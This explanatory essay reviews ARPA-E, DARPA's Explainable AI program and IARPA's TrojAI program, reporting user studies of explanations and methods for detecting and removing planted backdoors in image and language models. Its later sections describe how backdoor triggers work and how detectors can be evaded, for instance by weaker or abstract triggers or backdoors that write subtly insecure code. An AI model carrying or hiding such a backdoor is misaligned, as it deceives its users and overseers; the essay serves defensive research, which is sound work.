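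Both reviews asked the agency to learn more from its failures. Physics Today reported that the first review's committee wanted lessons from all projects, including terminated ones, and Lowry describes a similar request in the second review nine years later. The second review also found that ARPA-E now hires more late-career people and more from the national laboratories, and fewer whose experience is only in industry. If results depend on the managers' judgment, as the selection records suggest, findings about the managers of 2010 may not apply to their successors.

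The best recent evidence of additionality concerns scientists rather than companies. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared the publications of funded scientists with those of similar scientists without such a grant. After the award, the funded scientists' work moved closer to the subject of the grant. The shift was largest for ARPA-E and smaller for the National Science Foundation's traditional general calls. Some of these scientists may have been planning to change subjects when they applied, and moving into a field is only a first step toward discovery. Still, the result suggests that a program with a specific problem can attract people whom an open call would miss.

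### Copies that failed

ARPA-E is also the copy of DARPA that survived long enough to study. Congress created a Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency in 2002, inside the new department's science directorate, but it never gained DARPA's independence or reputation. People who write about the ARPA model usually treat this agency as a failure and blame its lack of control over its own budget and direction. That explanation is plausible, but a single case cannot show which missing feature mattered. The case does show that copying DARPA's name and organization chart is not enough to reproduce its success, and that judging the model by ARPA-E alone would make it look more reliable than it is.

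### Does interpretability meet the conditions?

Interpretability clearly meets the first condition if the funder chooses a specific purpose. Detecting hidden backdoors and warning an operator that a model is about to fail are both missions. "Understanding AI" is too vague to help a manager choose between two proposals. Curiosity-driven research fits an ordinary grant better.

The field is also clearly young, since researchers have not settled whether to study neurons or features, the sort of uncertainty found at the bottom of an S-curve. But people agree on what makes a battery better, so battery progress can be plotted on a curve, whereas interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of performance. A program might have to create a measure before its managers could tell a promising method from a stagnant one. Skeptics would add that a young technology may never improve much, and that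 the S-curve describes only the technologies that did.

People disagree most about the third condition. ARPA-E entered a field that venture investors had just left, whereas AI companies already pay for interpretability research and publish much of it. A new government program that funded the same methods would duplicate their work, as if ARPA-E had spent its first year on solar panels. The research system seems worse at producing common tests and negative results, which companies have little reason to fund. A government program could pay for these, and the results of Popp and colleagues suggest that its funding could also attract new researchers. But companies could still refuse access to the most capable models, however good the program manager is.

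## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's Explainable AI program, or XAI, began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. David Gunning designed it and was its first program manager, and Matt Turek later led it. XAI is the closest precedent for a government interpretability program, but Gunning wanted its explanations to help the people who use AI systems, such as intelligence analysts and drone operators, more than the researchers who build them. There was no agreed measure of a good explanation, so the program tested explanations on people.

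### The user's questions

Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could list each step they took. Neural networks worked much better but left no such record. The goal in DARPA's solicitation for the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In one of its examples, software recommends activity for an analyst to investigate but raises many false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which recommendations deserve more work.

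To trust a system appropriately, a user should accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation that increases trust in both cases has failed, even if users like it.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented at the Proposers Day, Gunning (2016) listed six questions that a user might ask a system. Two are about why it made a particular choice and why it didn't make a different one. The other four are about when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its mistakes. To answer those four, a user has to know how the system will behave in situations it hasn't encountered, which is much harder than understanding a single choice.

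DARPA split the research into three problems. Teams had to make models easier to explain, design interfaces to present the explanations, and use psychology to find out what people need from an explanation. DARPA suggested several strategies for the models. A team could modify a neural network so that it learned features people can name, or replace the network with something more readable, such as a list of if-then rules. The team could also leave the original model unchanged, vary its inputs, and fit a simpler model to its outputs.

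A simpler model only approximates the original, so its explanations may be unfaithful. DARPA even suggested that teams might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning. Ten years later, in its description of AI Forge, DARPA warned against explanations of this kind.

DARPA also assumed that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to explain. Gunning drew this trade-off as a graph, with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, and hoped to push the whole curve outward. He labeled the graph "notional", meaning that it did not plot real measurements. Turek still used a notional graph in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation from the program's last year, which suggests that the program had not found a common scale for explainability.

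### Teams, money and tests

The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a model classifies events in video, images and text, and a user decides which of its findings to pursue. In autonomy, a model controls a simulated vehicle or a player in a game, and a user decides when to rely on it.

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe eleven development teams, whose leaders included UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, SRI and Raytheon BBN. Five teams chose data analysis, three chose autonomy, and three chose both. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

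Before the program began, Gunning expected each development team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, excluding the psychologists and the evaluator. The actual awards may have differed.

The Naval Research Laboratory served as the independent evaluator. In the 18-month first phase, each team tested its system on a problem it chose. DARPA planned a 30-month second phase in which the teams would face common problems and the evaluator would also test ordinary machine learning systems as baselines. This would have resembled the common task method that Charles Wayne used for speech. But two years into the program, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the second-phase problems together, and Turek's final summary pools the teams' user studies without ranking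 the teams. A common test would have been hard to design because one team's system answered questions about photographs while another's played a strategy game.

The evaluator's framework had five main measures of an explanation:

- **Quality:** whether the explanation has the features that psychologists expect of a good one.
- **Satisfaction:** whether users find it clear, complete and useful.
- **Mental model:** whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations.
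- **Task performance:** whether users do their own work better.
- **Appropriate trust:** whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to.

Teams were to compare users who received full explanations with users who received partial explanations or none, and with users of a standard system that could not produce explanations. The partial explanations would help teams find out which part of an explanation was effective.

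DARPA gave the psychologists a more ambitious assignment, which was to build a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. Teams could then have tested some ideas without recruiting participants. By 2019 the schedule listed a "theoretical model" instead. The psychologists had produced a diagram of how explanations lead to understanding, trust and better performance, along with ways to measure each step. These helped in designing experiments, but teams still had to run them.

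### The Oregon State experiment

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the program's tests of this kind, in which an AI agent played a simple strategy game built for the experiment. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Each turn, it had to attack an object in one quadrant, gaining points for harming enemies and losing points for harming friends or taking damage. It had learned to play by trial and error over 30,000 games.

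The researchers explained the agent's choices in two ways. One was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. To make it, they changed one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy or changing the object's health by 30%, and measured how much the agent's predicted score changed. Objects with a large effect appeared brighter.

Reward bars show the types of points the agent expects from each possible attack. If *s* is the state of the game and *a* is an attack, the agent's total prediction is

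*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*),

where each term covers one type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Suppose the agent expects 120 points from harming an enemy fort and a loss of 50 from damage to friends, for a total of 70. Another attack might promise only 80 points but no losses. The agent would choose the second attack, and the bars would show why. Since the agent really does add up these six numbers to make its choice, the bars are faithful by construction, although they don't show how it arrived at each number.

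The 124 participants were mostly students, and none had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. The researchers divided them into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw the attack and any explanation their group received. An explanation could therefore improve only their later predictions. After about two hours, they wrote a description of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored against a rubric.

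Participants who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. The reward bars revealed a flaw in the agent, which often predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars.

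The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. On the tenth decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some of them tried to use everything they had seen, while people without explanations could succeed with a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

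The explanations helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict what it would do. If the researchers had collected only the written descriptions, the combined explanation would have looked like a clear success. The game was artificial and the experiment was short, so longer training might have produced better predictions.

The team then changed how people used explanations. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes a procedure adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews, in which soldiers discuss what they expected to happen, what happened and why. Participants answered similar questions about an AI agent that played a version of the game StarCraft II. With the procedure, they filed an average of 13.2 reports of flaws in the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 without it.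 They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct, so they weren't simply guessing more often.

This is a real gain in detecting faults, but both groups had the same explanations. The experiment therefore shows the value of the procedure, but it does not show whether people using it would have found as many flaws by watching the agent play without the explanations.

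### What the program concluded

According to Turek, XAI's user studies had about 12,700 participants. About 10,800 did an experiment unsupervised, often on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Turek reports that users prefer systems that give explanations with their decisions over systems that give only decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

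The finding about preferences is the easiest to misuse, because people may prefer an explanation either because it helps them or because it reassures them, and a satisfaction survey can't distinguish the two. Turek also reports that users trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could give it advice than when they only received explanations. Higher trust is desirable only if it is warranted. Turek says the advice also made the driving safer, which is better evidence that the advice helped than the increase in trust is.

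Some of the program's technical results did not depend on opinions. UC Berkeley researchers used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training, and then to correct its answers. Accuracy rose modestly over the baseline, from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

In another study, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. That could help them anticipate the algorithm's mistakes, but it isn't evidence of better diagnoses.

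### Maps that ignore the model

While XAI was running, researchers elsewhere found that some popular explanations had little to do with the models they were supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the important pixels in a picture. The simplest calculates the gradient, which is how much the model's score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values as it works backward through the network and produces sharper pictures.

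In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The new network could only guess on unfamiliar pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on correct labels.

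Maps made from plain gradients and from the Grad-CAM method passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when the researchers randomized the whole network, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in any picture without using a trained model. A person judging by eye could easily approve such a map, because a sharp outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason to answer "bird".

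These results are a serious problem for any program that relies on user satisfaction, because users might rate a map highly even if it would look the same for a broken model. But the results do not discredit all of XAI's methods. The Raytheon BBN team used Grad-CAM, which passed, and the Oregon State team made its maps by changing objects in the game, which is a different technique from the ones that failed.

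Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can also fail the tests because of a peculiarity of the pictures. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each picture contains one digit and nothing else. A trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the digit, so similar maps could be correct for both.

They therefore designed tasks in which they knew what a correct map should show. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a chosen group determined the right answer. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while maps for untrained networks highlighted both objects. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed this test.

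Yona and Greenfeld's objection weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation in general, but someone who uses it on ordinary photographs still can't tell whether its map reflects the model. They also conclude that passing the original tests proves little, because a method can respond to the model and still highlight the wrong things. Their composite pictures, a form of planted ground truth, allow a stricter test than checking whether a map changes.

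### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few researchers followed XAI's example of testing explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a database of academic papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts had terms suggesting human testing, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

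The true share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", so it would have missed the Oregon State experiment, whose abstract uses that phrase. The total also includes papers on methods meant for engineers, which may not need a test on the public. Suh and colleagues cite a smaller review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested on users. They point out that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include such a test.

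Some of the tests they found were poor. Researchers asked people whether a system was explainable, yes or no, or compared their own explanation with one that contained obvious errors. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. XAI was unusual by this standard because it required user studies and measured more than opinions. Its studies had 12,700 participants, which is good evidence that the program paid for research the field would otherwise have neglected. However, many participants were online volunteers or students, not the analysts and operators DARPA wanted to help.

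### How much explanations add

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) estimated the average benefit by combining results from 27 articles on experiments in which people chose among set answers. The experiments came from across the field, not only from DARPA's teams.

In the first of Haag's two comparisons, with 4,589 participants, people who received an AI's answers and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no help. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points around the average, that is a gain of about 5 points. But this comparison can't separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of the answers.

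The second comparison, with 7,706 participants, isolates the effect of explanations, since both groups saw the AI's answers but only one saw explanations. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, or less than 1 point on the same test. It was 0.28 in the experiments with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 in the most carefully conducted ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation, such as highlighting important inputs or showing similar examples.

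Defenders of explanations can reply that an average score hides the cases that matter. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. A user who always accepts its advice scores 90. With explanations, the user catches four of the ten errors but also rejects three correct answers, so the score rises only to 91. If a missed error kills people and a rejected correct answer wastes only a few minutes, catching those four errors is a large benefit. This fits Turek's conclusion that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, but to show the benefit, researchers would have to report caught errors and rejected correct answers separately.

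Haag's analysis also leaves out tasks such as finding flaws in an agent's reasoning, where Oregon State had its best result. An engineer who can spend hours examining a system may get more from an explanation than a user who has seconds to accept or reject an answer. Still, XAI's main promise was to help end users, and their average gain looks small.

### What lasted

The program's clearest legacy is its methods for testing explanations. Its technical legacy is harder to trace because many of the ideas it used were older. Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation predate the program. So does the best-known method for fitting a simple model to a black box, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016 and DARPA cited in its solicitation.

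Some of the researchers had also begun this work before DARPA funded them. At least four of the eleven development teams included researchers whose earlier work the solicitation cites. Margaret Burnett of Oregon State, for example, had helped build and test explanations for a simple text classifier in 2015. She would probably have continued this research without DARPA, but the funding let the Oregon State group work with more complex AI agents and run a series of experiments, each building on what had failed in the previous one.

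The work closest to today's interpretability research came from Antonio Torralba's group at MIT, which developed a method called Network Dissection. It matches individual neurons to concepts by checking which parts of many labeled pictures make each neuron fire. The group included David Bau, who later founded a public facility for studying large models. Torralba belonged to the Raytheon BBN team, and the progress report *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) included Network Dissection among the program's approaches. The team planned to turn the labels into explanations, such as "this is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

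It is unclear whether DARPA paid for Network Dissection. Much of the work was probably done before the program began, since Gunning presented it only six months later. Gunning and Aha also trace the idea of matching neurons to concepts to a 2015 paper. DARPA more likely helped extend this research than start it. There is even less reason to credit XAI with the sparse autoencoders that company laboratories developed later.

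A tool from Carnegie Mellon came closest to meeting a strict test. DARPA and IARPA jointly applied it to image classifiers with hidden backdoors. The tool generates altered pictures that suggest possible triggers, and a person then tests whether these make the classifier err as expected. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool detected backdoors better than the automated systems of the time. Unlike the students in Oregon, these users were looking for something an examiner could know was there.

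## IARPA's program to detect hidden backdoors in AI models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, built a program around backdoors that its own examiners had put into models. It announced the program, TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), in February 2019 and started work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program to more kinds of AI and to the repair of altered models. The research teams finished in December 2024.

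The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026 and describes both successes and failures. Its authors ran the program, tested the detectors or built them, so their praise for the program deserves more caution than their admissions of failure.

IARPA's *TrojAI* web page lists Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the program's four lead performers. They worked with university groups, including one at Purdue. NIST, the standards agency, ran the tests with three other research organizations.

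### A question with a known answer

IARPA gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A backdoor might make it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch, the trigger, as a civilian. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because few test pictures would show the patch. TrojAI assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from someone else and can't see how it was trained, so any evidence of a backdoor has to come from the model itself.

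Whether a model contains a backdoor is a well-posed question about its insides because the answer is yes or no, and the examiners, who prepared every model, know which. That answer serves as the reference answer for the test, as the transcript did in DARPA's speech tests.

Still, a model without a backdoor also makes consistent mistakes if it was badly trained or if someone feeds it an adversarial example, an input designed to fool it. The examiners therefore tried to make all their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, and they left out more than 28,000 that fell short or that they didn't need. Even so, detectors raised false alarms throughout the program.

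### How the tests worked

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each on one kind of task. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds on image classification, language, object detection, game playing, cybersecurity and, from April 2024, large language models. A detection round went as follows:

1. The examiners trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually divided it into training, test and holdout sets.
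2. NIST published the training set and said which models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors.
3. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software it needs to run, and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the detector on the hidden test models, on a machine with no internet connection. For each model, the detector returned the probability of a backdoor.
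5. A public leaderboard showed the scores. Teams could try again roughly every 12 hours.
6. NIST ran the best detectors on the holdout models, to check whether teams had adapted to the test set through repeated attempts.

The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. The examiners built 19,264 models over the whole program. Teams from outside the program could also enter.

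NIST kept the test models sequestered, which prevented researchers from studying suspicious ones by hand. Sending the models to the teams and asking for answers would have been simpler, but IARPA wanted tools that worked without an expert. The sequestered test was harder for the teams because their detectors had to run unattended on someone else's computer, and research software often runs only when its author is there to supervise it.

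### Targets and scores

The main score was at first the cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a detector gives to the right answer. If *p* is the detector's probability that a model has a backdoor, its loss on that model is

−ln *p* if the model has a backdoor, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not.

The score is the average loss over all the models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores ln 2, or about 0.693. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the first-round target was a score below 0.3465, half of that. A detector that always gave the right answer a probability of 71% would narrowly meet it.

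Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a detector classifies 95 of 100 models correctly. If it assigns 90% probability to every verdict, it scores 0.22 and meets the target. If it assigns 99.99%, it scores 0.46 and fails, although its verdicts are the same. Teams quickly learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting the ones they submitted. The program later switched its main score to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so this adjustment doesn't improve the score.

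Four teams met the first round's target on the test models. On the holdout models, IceTorch met it again with a score of 0.225 and an AUROC of 0.97, as did Perspecta with a score of 0.281 and an AUROC of 0.92. The other two missed it, scoring about 0.40 and 0.41. With only 100 models, their margins of error were about 0.12 and 0.13, so they may have missed by chance. NIST concluded that the teams collectively had not overfitted their detectors to the particular models in the test.

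The April 2024 round used fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, according to NIST's *TrojAI llm-pretrain-apr2024 Train Dataset*. The best detectors from four teams reached an AUROC of 1, meaning they ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. But Reese and colleagues report cross-entropies of 0.32 for Purdue's detector and 0.28 for SRI's, both worse than IceTorch's four years earlier. The two detectors ranked the models correctly but assigned them less confident probabilities.

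This round had only 12 test models. If six had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models are too few to test a detector against the many kinds of backdoor an attacker might choose.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams settled on two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. The International Computer Science Institute, for example, calculated statistics such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer. It then trained an ordinary classifier on the statistics of models already known to have a backdoor or not. On models that detect malicious PDF files, the method reached an AUROC of 0.99 and took about ten minutes for the whole round. On a later object detection round, it reached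 only 0.75.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that when a trigger makes a network give the same answer for every kind of picture, the last-layer weights leading to that answer tend to add up to an unusually large total, which a standard test for outliers can find. Their explanation is that a much wider range of internal activity has to lead to that answer than to any other.

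Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, program manager Kristopher Reese gave the example of a yellow sticky note that makes a model mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. With no information about the note, the detector starts with ordinary pictures of stop signs and changes them little by little, each time in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. If one small change makes the model give the same wrong answer for many different pictures, that change is a candidate trigger.

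Text is harder because words can't change gradually. A Purdue method called PICCOLO gets around this by treating an unknown word as a blend of every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts the blend until the model makes mistakes, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that dominate the blend. PICCOLO's AUROC was around 0.9 on 3,839 language models.

In one object detection round, existing search methods needed about 50 hours per model, but the limit was 10 minutes. Purdue's group cut this to a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising combinations of objects and wrong answers.

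Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew. It also produces better evidence, because anyone can add a candidate trigger to new pictures and see whether the model errs, whereas weight analysis usually gives only a probability. A reconstructed trigger is a prediction about the model's behavior, which brings it closer to an explanation.

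### What did the linear classifier learn?

One of the simplest detectors was among the best. In the IARPA-funded paper *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a linear classifier could separate clean models from altered ones. They selected the 1,000 weights that best distinguished the two groups in the training set and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a fixed number, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the model was altered. When all the models came from a common starting model, they first subtracted its weights to isolate what later training had changed.

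They used the same method in every round, while most competitors tailored theirs. The table compares their method's AUROC with that of the best competing method.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game playing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
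| 16 | Game playing | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Rounds 10 and 13 had the same task but very different results. Round 10 used one dataset and two types of network. Round 13 used more varied models, and its test models differed from the training models in their triggers and other properties. In that round, the linear classifier did little better than guessing, while a trigger inversion method scored 0.93. Trigger inversion looks for behavior, and a backdoor has to produce wrong answers however the examiners built the model.

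The classifier may therefore have learned a trace of how the test models were made. Reese and colleagues say that detection is much easier when all the models in a round start from the same source, because a detector can compare each one with the original. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 labeled models of the same type to learn from, which a buyer with a single unfamiliar model would not have.

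But backdoors can leave a trace that is shared across triggers and starting weights, at least when the same people build all the models in the same way. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small models from random starting weights, using two triggers. They sorted the weights in each layer by size, so that the arbitrary order of neurons no longer mattered. A classifier trained on only one trigger could then detect the other, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 1.00.

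Nobody has fully explained this mark. In one round, Huster and colleagues found that the average size of a model's weights was useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones, even though a backdoored model might be expected to need larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that looked at the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time. The researchers acknowledge there is "not a strong justification for why these particular features should be effective".

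The linear classifier is a real advance in detection. It outperformed tailored methods on models its developers had never seen, and it could be useful to an organization that builds hundreds of similar models. But it doesn't reveal what the trigger is or what the model will do when the trigger appears. IARPA could have tested how much the classifier depends on how the examiners built the models by asking one laboratory to build the training models and another to build the test models, without sharing their methods.

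### Overfitting to a round

The examiners studied two ways a good score could be misleading. A team might overfit to the particular models it had seen, or specialize in one round's kind of model and do badly on other kinds.

A check for overfitting compared how detectors from the February 2021 image round scored on the training, test and holdout models. Many did better on the training models. Early entries from one team, which included Purdue and Rutgers, did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. The team's next entry scored worse on the training set but better on the others, which suggests that its detector no longer overfit. Detectors did not do noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the sequestered test had kept teams from learning the hidden answers through repeated submissions.

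Detectors were still specialized. The examiners ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and most did much worse than in their own. Arm's team did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. The Purdue and Rutgers team improved, and by the third of these rounds some of its detectors also did well on models from the first. Because all three rounds involved image classification, these results suggest that even a modest change in the models could defeat a detector.

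The weakness came from the design of the rounds. NIST kept the test models secret but made them in much the same way as the training models it had published, so competitors knew roughly what to expect. The same was true of DARPA's yearly speech evaluations, which used the common task method. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset in question and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

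A later analysis found that many detectors worked across different network types but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the number of passes a model had made through its training data. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign of how much effort teams put into tuning for each round. To encourage more general methods, the program cut the number of training models from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the April 2024 round, and most teams adapted.

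Transferring techniques between domains was even harder. A technique for images often failed on language, and even when the basic idea worked in both, adapting it took a lot of work. SRI had more success within a single domain. Its detector for game-playing models measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the model's choices, and scored 0.99 on one game. It scored 0.98 on a randomized version of the game without tuning.

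The examiners also combined detectors from different teams. These combinations beat those made from a single team's detectors, which is another reason to fund several approaches at once.

### Clean models that raise alarms

Some models that nobody had altered still set off the detectors. A model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and someone could exploit that shortcut much like a trigger. The final report calls these shortcuts "natural" trojans. In another of its examples, a model that identifies buildings from the air learns to associate soccer fields with schools, so an army could disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field on it.

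Purdue's group developed a filter called Ex-Ray for such cases. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activity distinguishes two ordinary classes. It then finds the neurons that matter when a candidate trigger makes the model confuse those classes. If the two sets largely overlap, the candidate is probably exploiting a normal difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. The filter raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%. This is one of the few times TrojAI researchers used an account of a model's internal features to improve detection.

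The examiners worried that natural trojans might make the labels "clean" and "altered" unreliable, so they searched for small patches that would fool the traffic sign models from round 11. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, clean models were about as easy to fool as altered ones. But none of the remaining patches that matched the planted triggers in size and position worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The examiners concluded that the labels still held and that natural trojans did not seem to have distorted the scores.

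TrojAI focused on whether someone had tampered with a model because the examiners could answer that question. But a buyer also needs to know whether the model is safe to use. A patch that fools a traffic sign model 70% of the time is dangerous whether or not anyone planted that weakness.

### Incomplete repairs

The second phase asked whether teams could remove a backdoor without ruining the model. The examiners measured this with a score they called fidelity:

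fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *A*₁/*A*₀.

*S* is how often the trigger works, *A* is the model's accuracy on normal inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. Suppose a trigger that always worked now works 10% of the time, and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. The fidelity is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For a clean model, the fidelity is just the second factor.

SRI's best method for image models corrected a model's internal activity as the model processed each picture, and it scored above 0.9. Language models were much harder to repair. The best score in a December 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard was 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after that team's repairs.

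Even a score of 0.52 makes the method look more effective than it was, because a program that left every model unchanged would have averaged 0.43. The averages in the same snapshot imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, and such a program would have scored 1 on each of those and 0 on the rest. One entry reduced the triggers' success to about 40%, but it also cut the models' scores on a general knowledge test by more than half.

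Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. A defender can make a known trigger less effective but can't be certain that nothing remains, and a repair applied to a clean model may only make it worse.

### Language models outgrow the methods

The perfect scores of April 2024 are hard to reconcile with the final report's conclusion that large language models are a "security crisis" for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. The difference is due to the kind of backdoor used in that round, in which both the trigger and the response it produced were fixed strings of words.

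Purdue's winning method, BAIT, used this by searching for the response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a particular sentence will continue it with unusual confidence once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. On a larger collection of 125 language models, most of which Purdue's group had prepared, it averaged an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

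This result is impressive, but BAIT can only find backdoors that make a model output a fixed sentence. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code would produce different text each time. Triggers can also be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, and there are far too many of these to search one by one.

Even fixed triggers could be hard to detect if they worked less reliably. The April 2024 round included only altered models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The examiners later ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models with weaker triggers. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. In an earlier question answering round, the same kind of change had lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. An attacker whose trigger reaches a model thousands of times may need it to work only occasionally, so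 the 95% rule excluded a realistic threat.

The program's largest models had 9 billion parameters (learned numbers). Reese and colleagues write that models are growing faster than the defenses, and that more systems still need study, including larger models, reasoning models and AI agents.

### Looking inside for the backdoor

Most TrojAI detectors only had to determine whether a backdoor was present. In a smaller study, examiners at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute investigated whether interpretability methods could show how a backdoor works inside a model.

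They began with sparse autoencoders. They compared one clean model with one altered model whose trigger was the word "playfully", and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Some features seemed meaningful, such as one that responded to words about music and other media.

If the autoencoders had found a feature for the backdoor, the trigger should have changed which features were active in the altered model but not in the clean one. To measure this, the researchers compared two sets of texts, dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If two sets had 40 active features each and shared 30, the overlap would be 30/50, or 0.6. As a control, they also used texts with the harmless word "talkative".

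The overlap was indeed lower in several layers of the altered model. But it was also lower in a control comparison using texts without the trigger, so the researchers could not attribute the difference to the backdoor. This result doesn't show that sparse autoencoders can't find backdoors, since the study covered only one altered model. The researchers also recorded features only at neutral words, such as years and city names, and would have missed a feature active only at the trigger itself.

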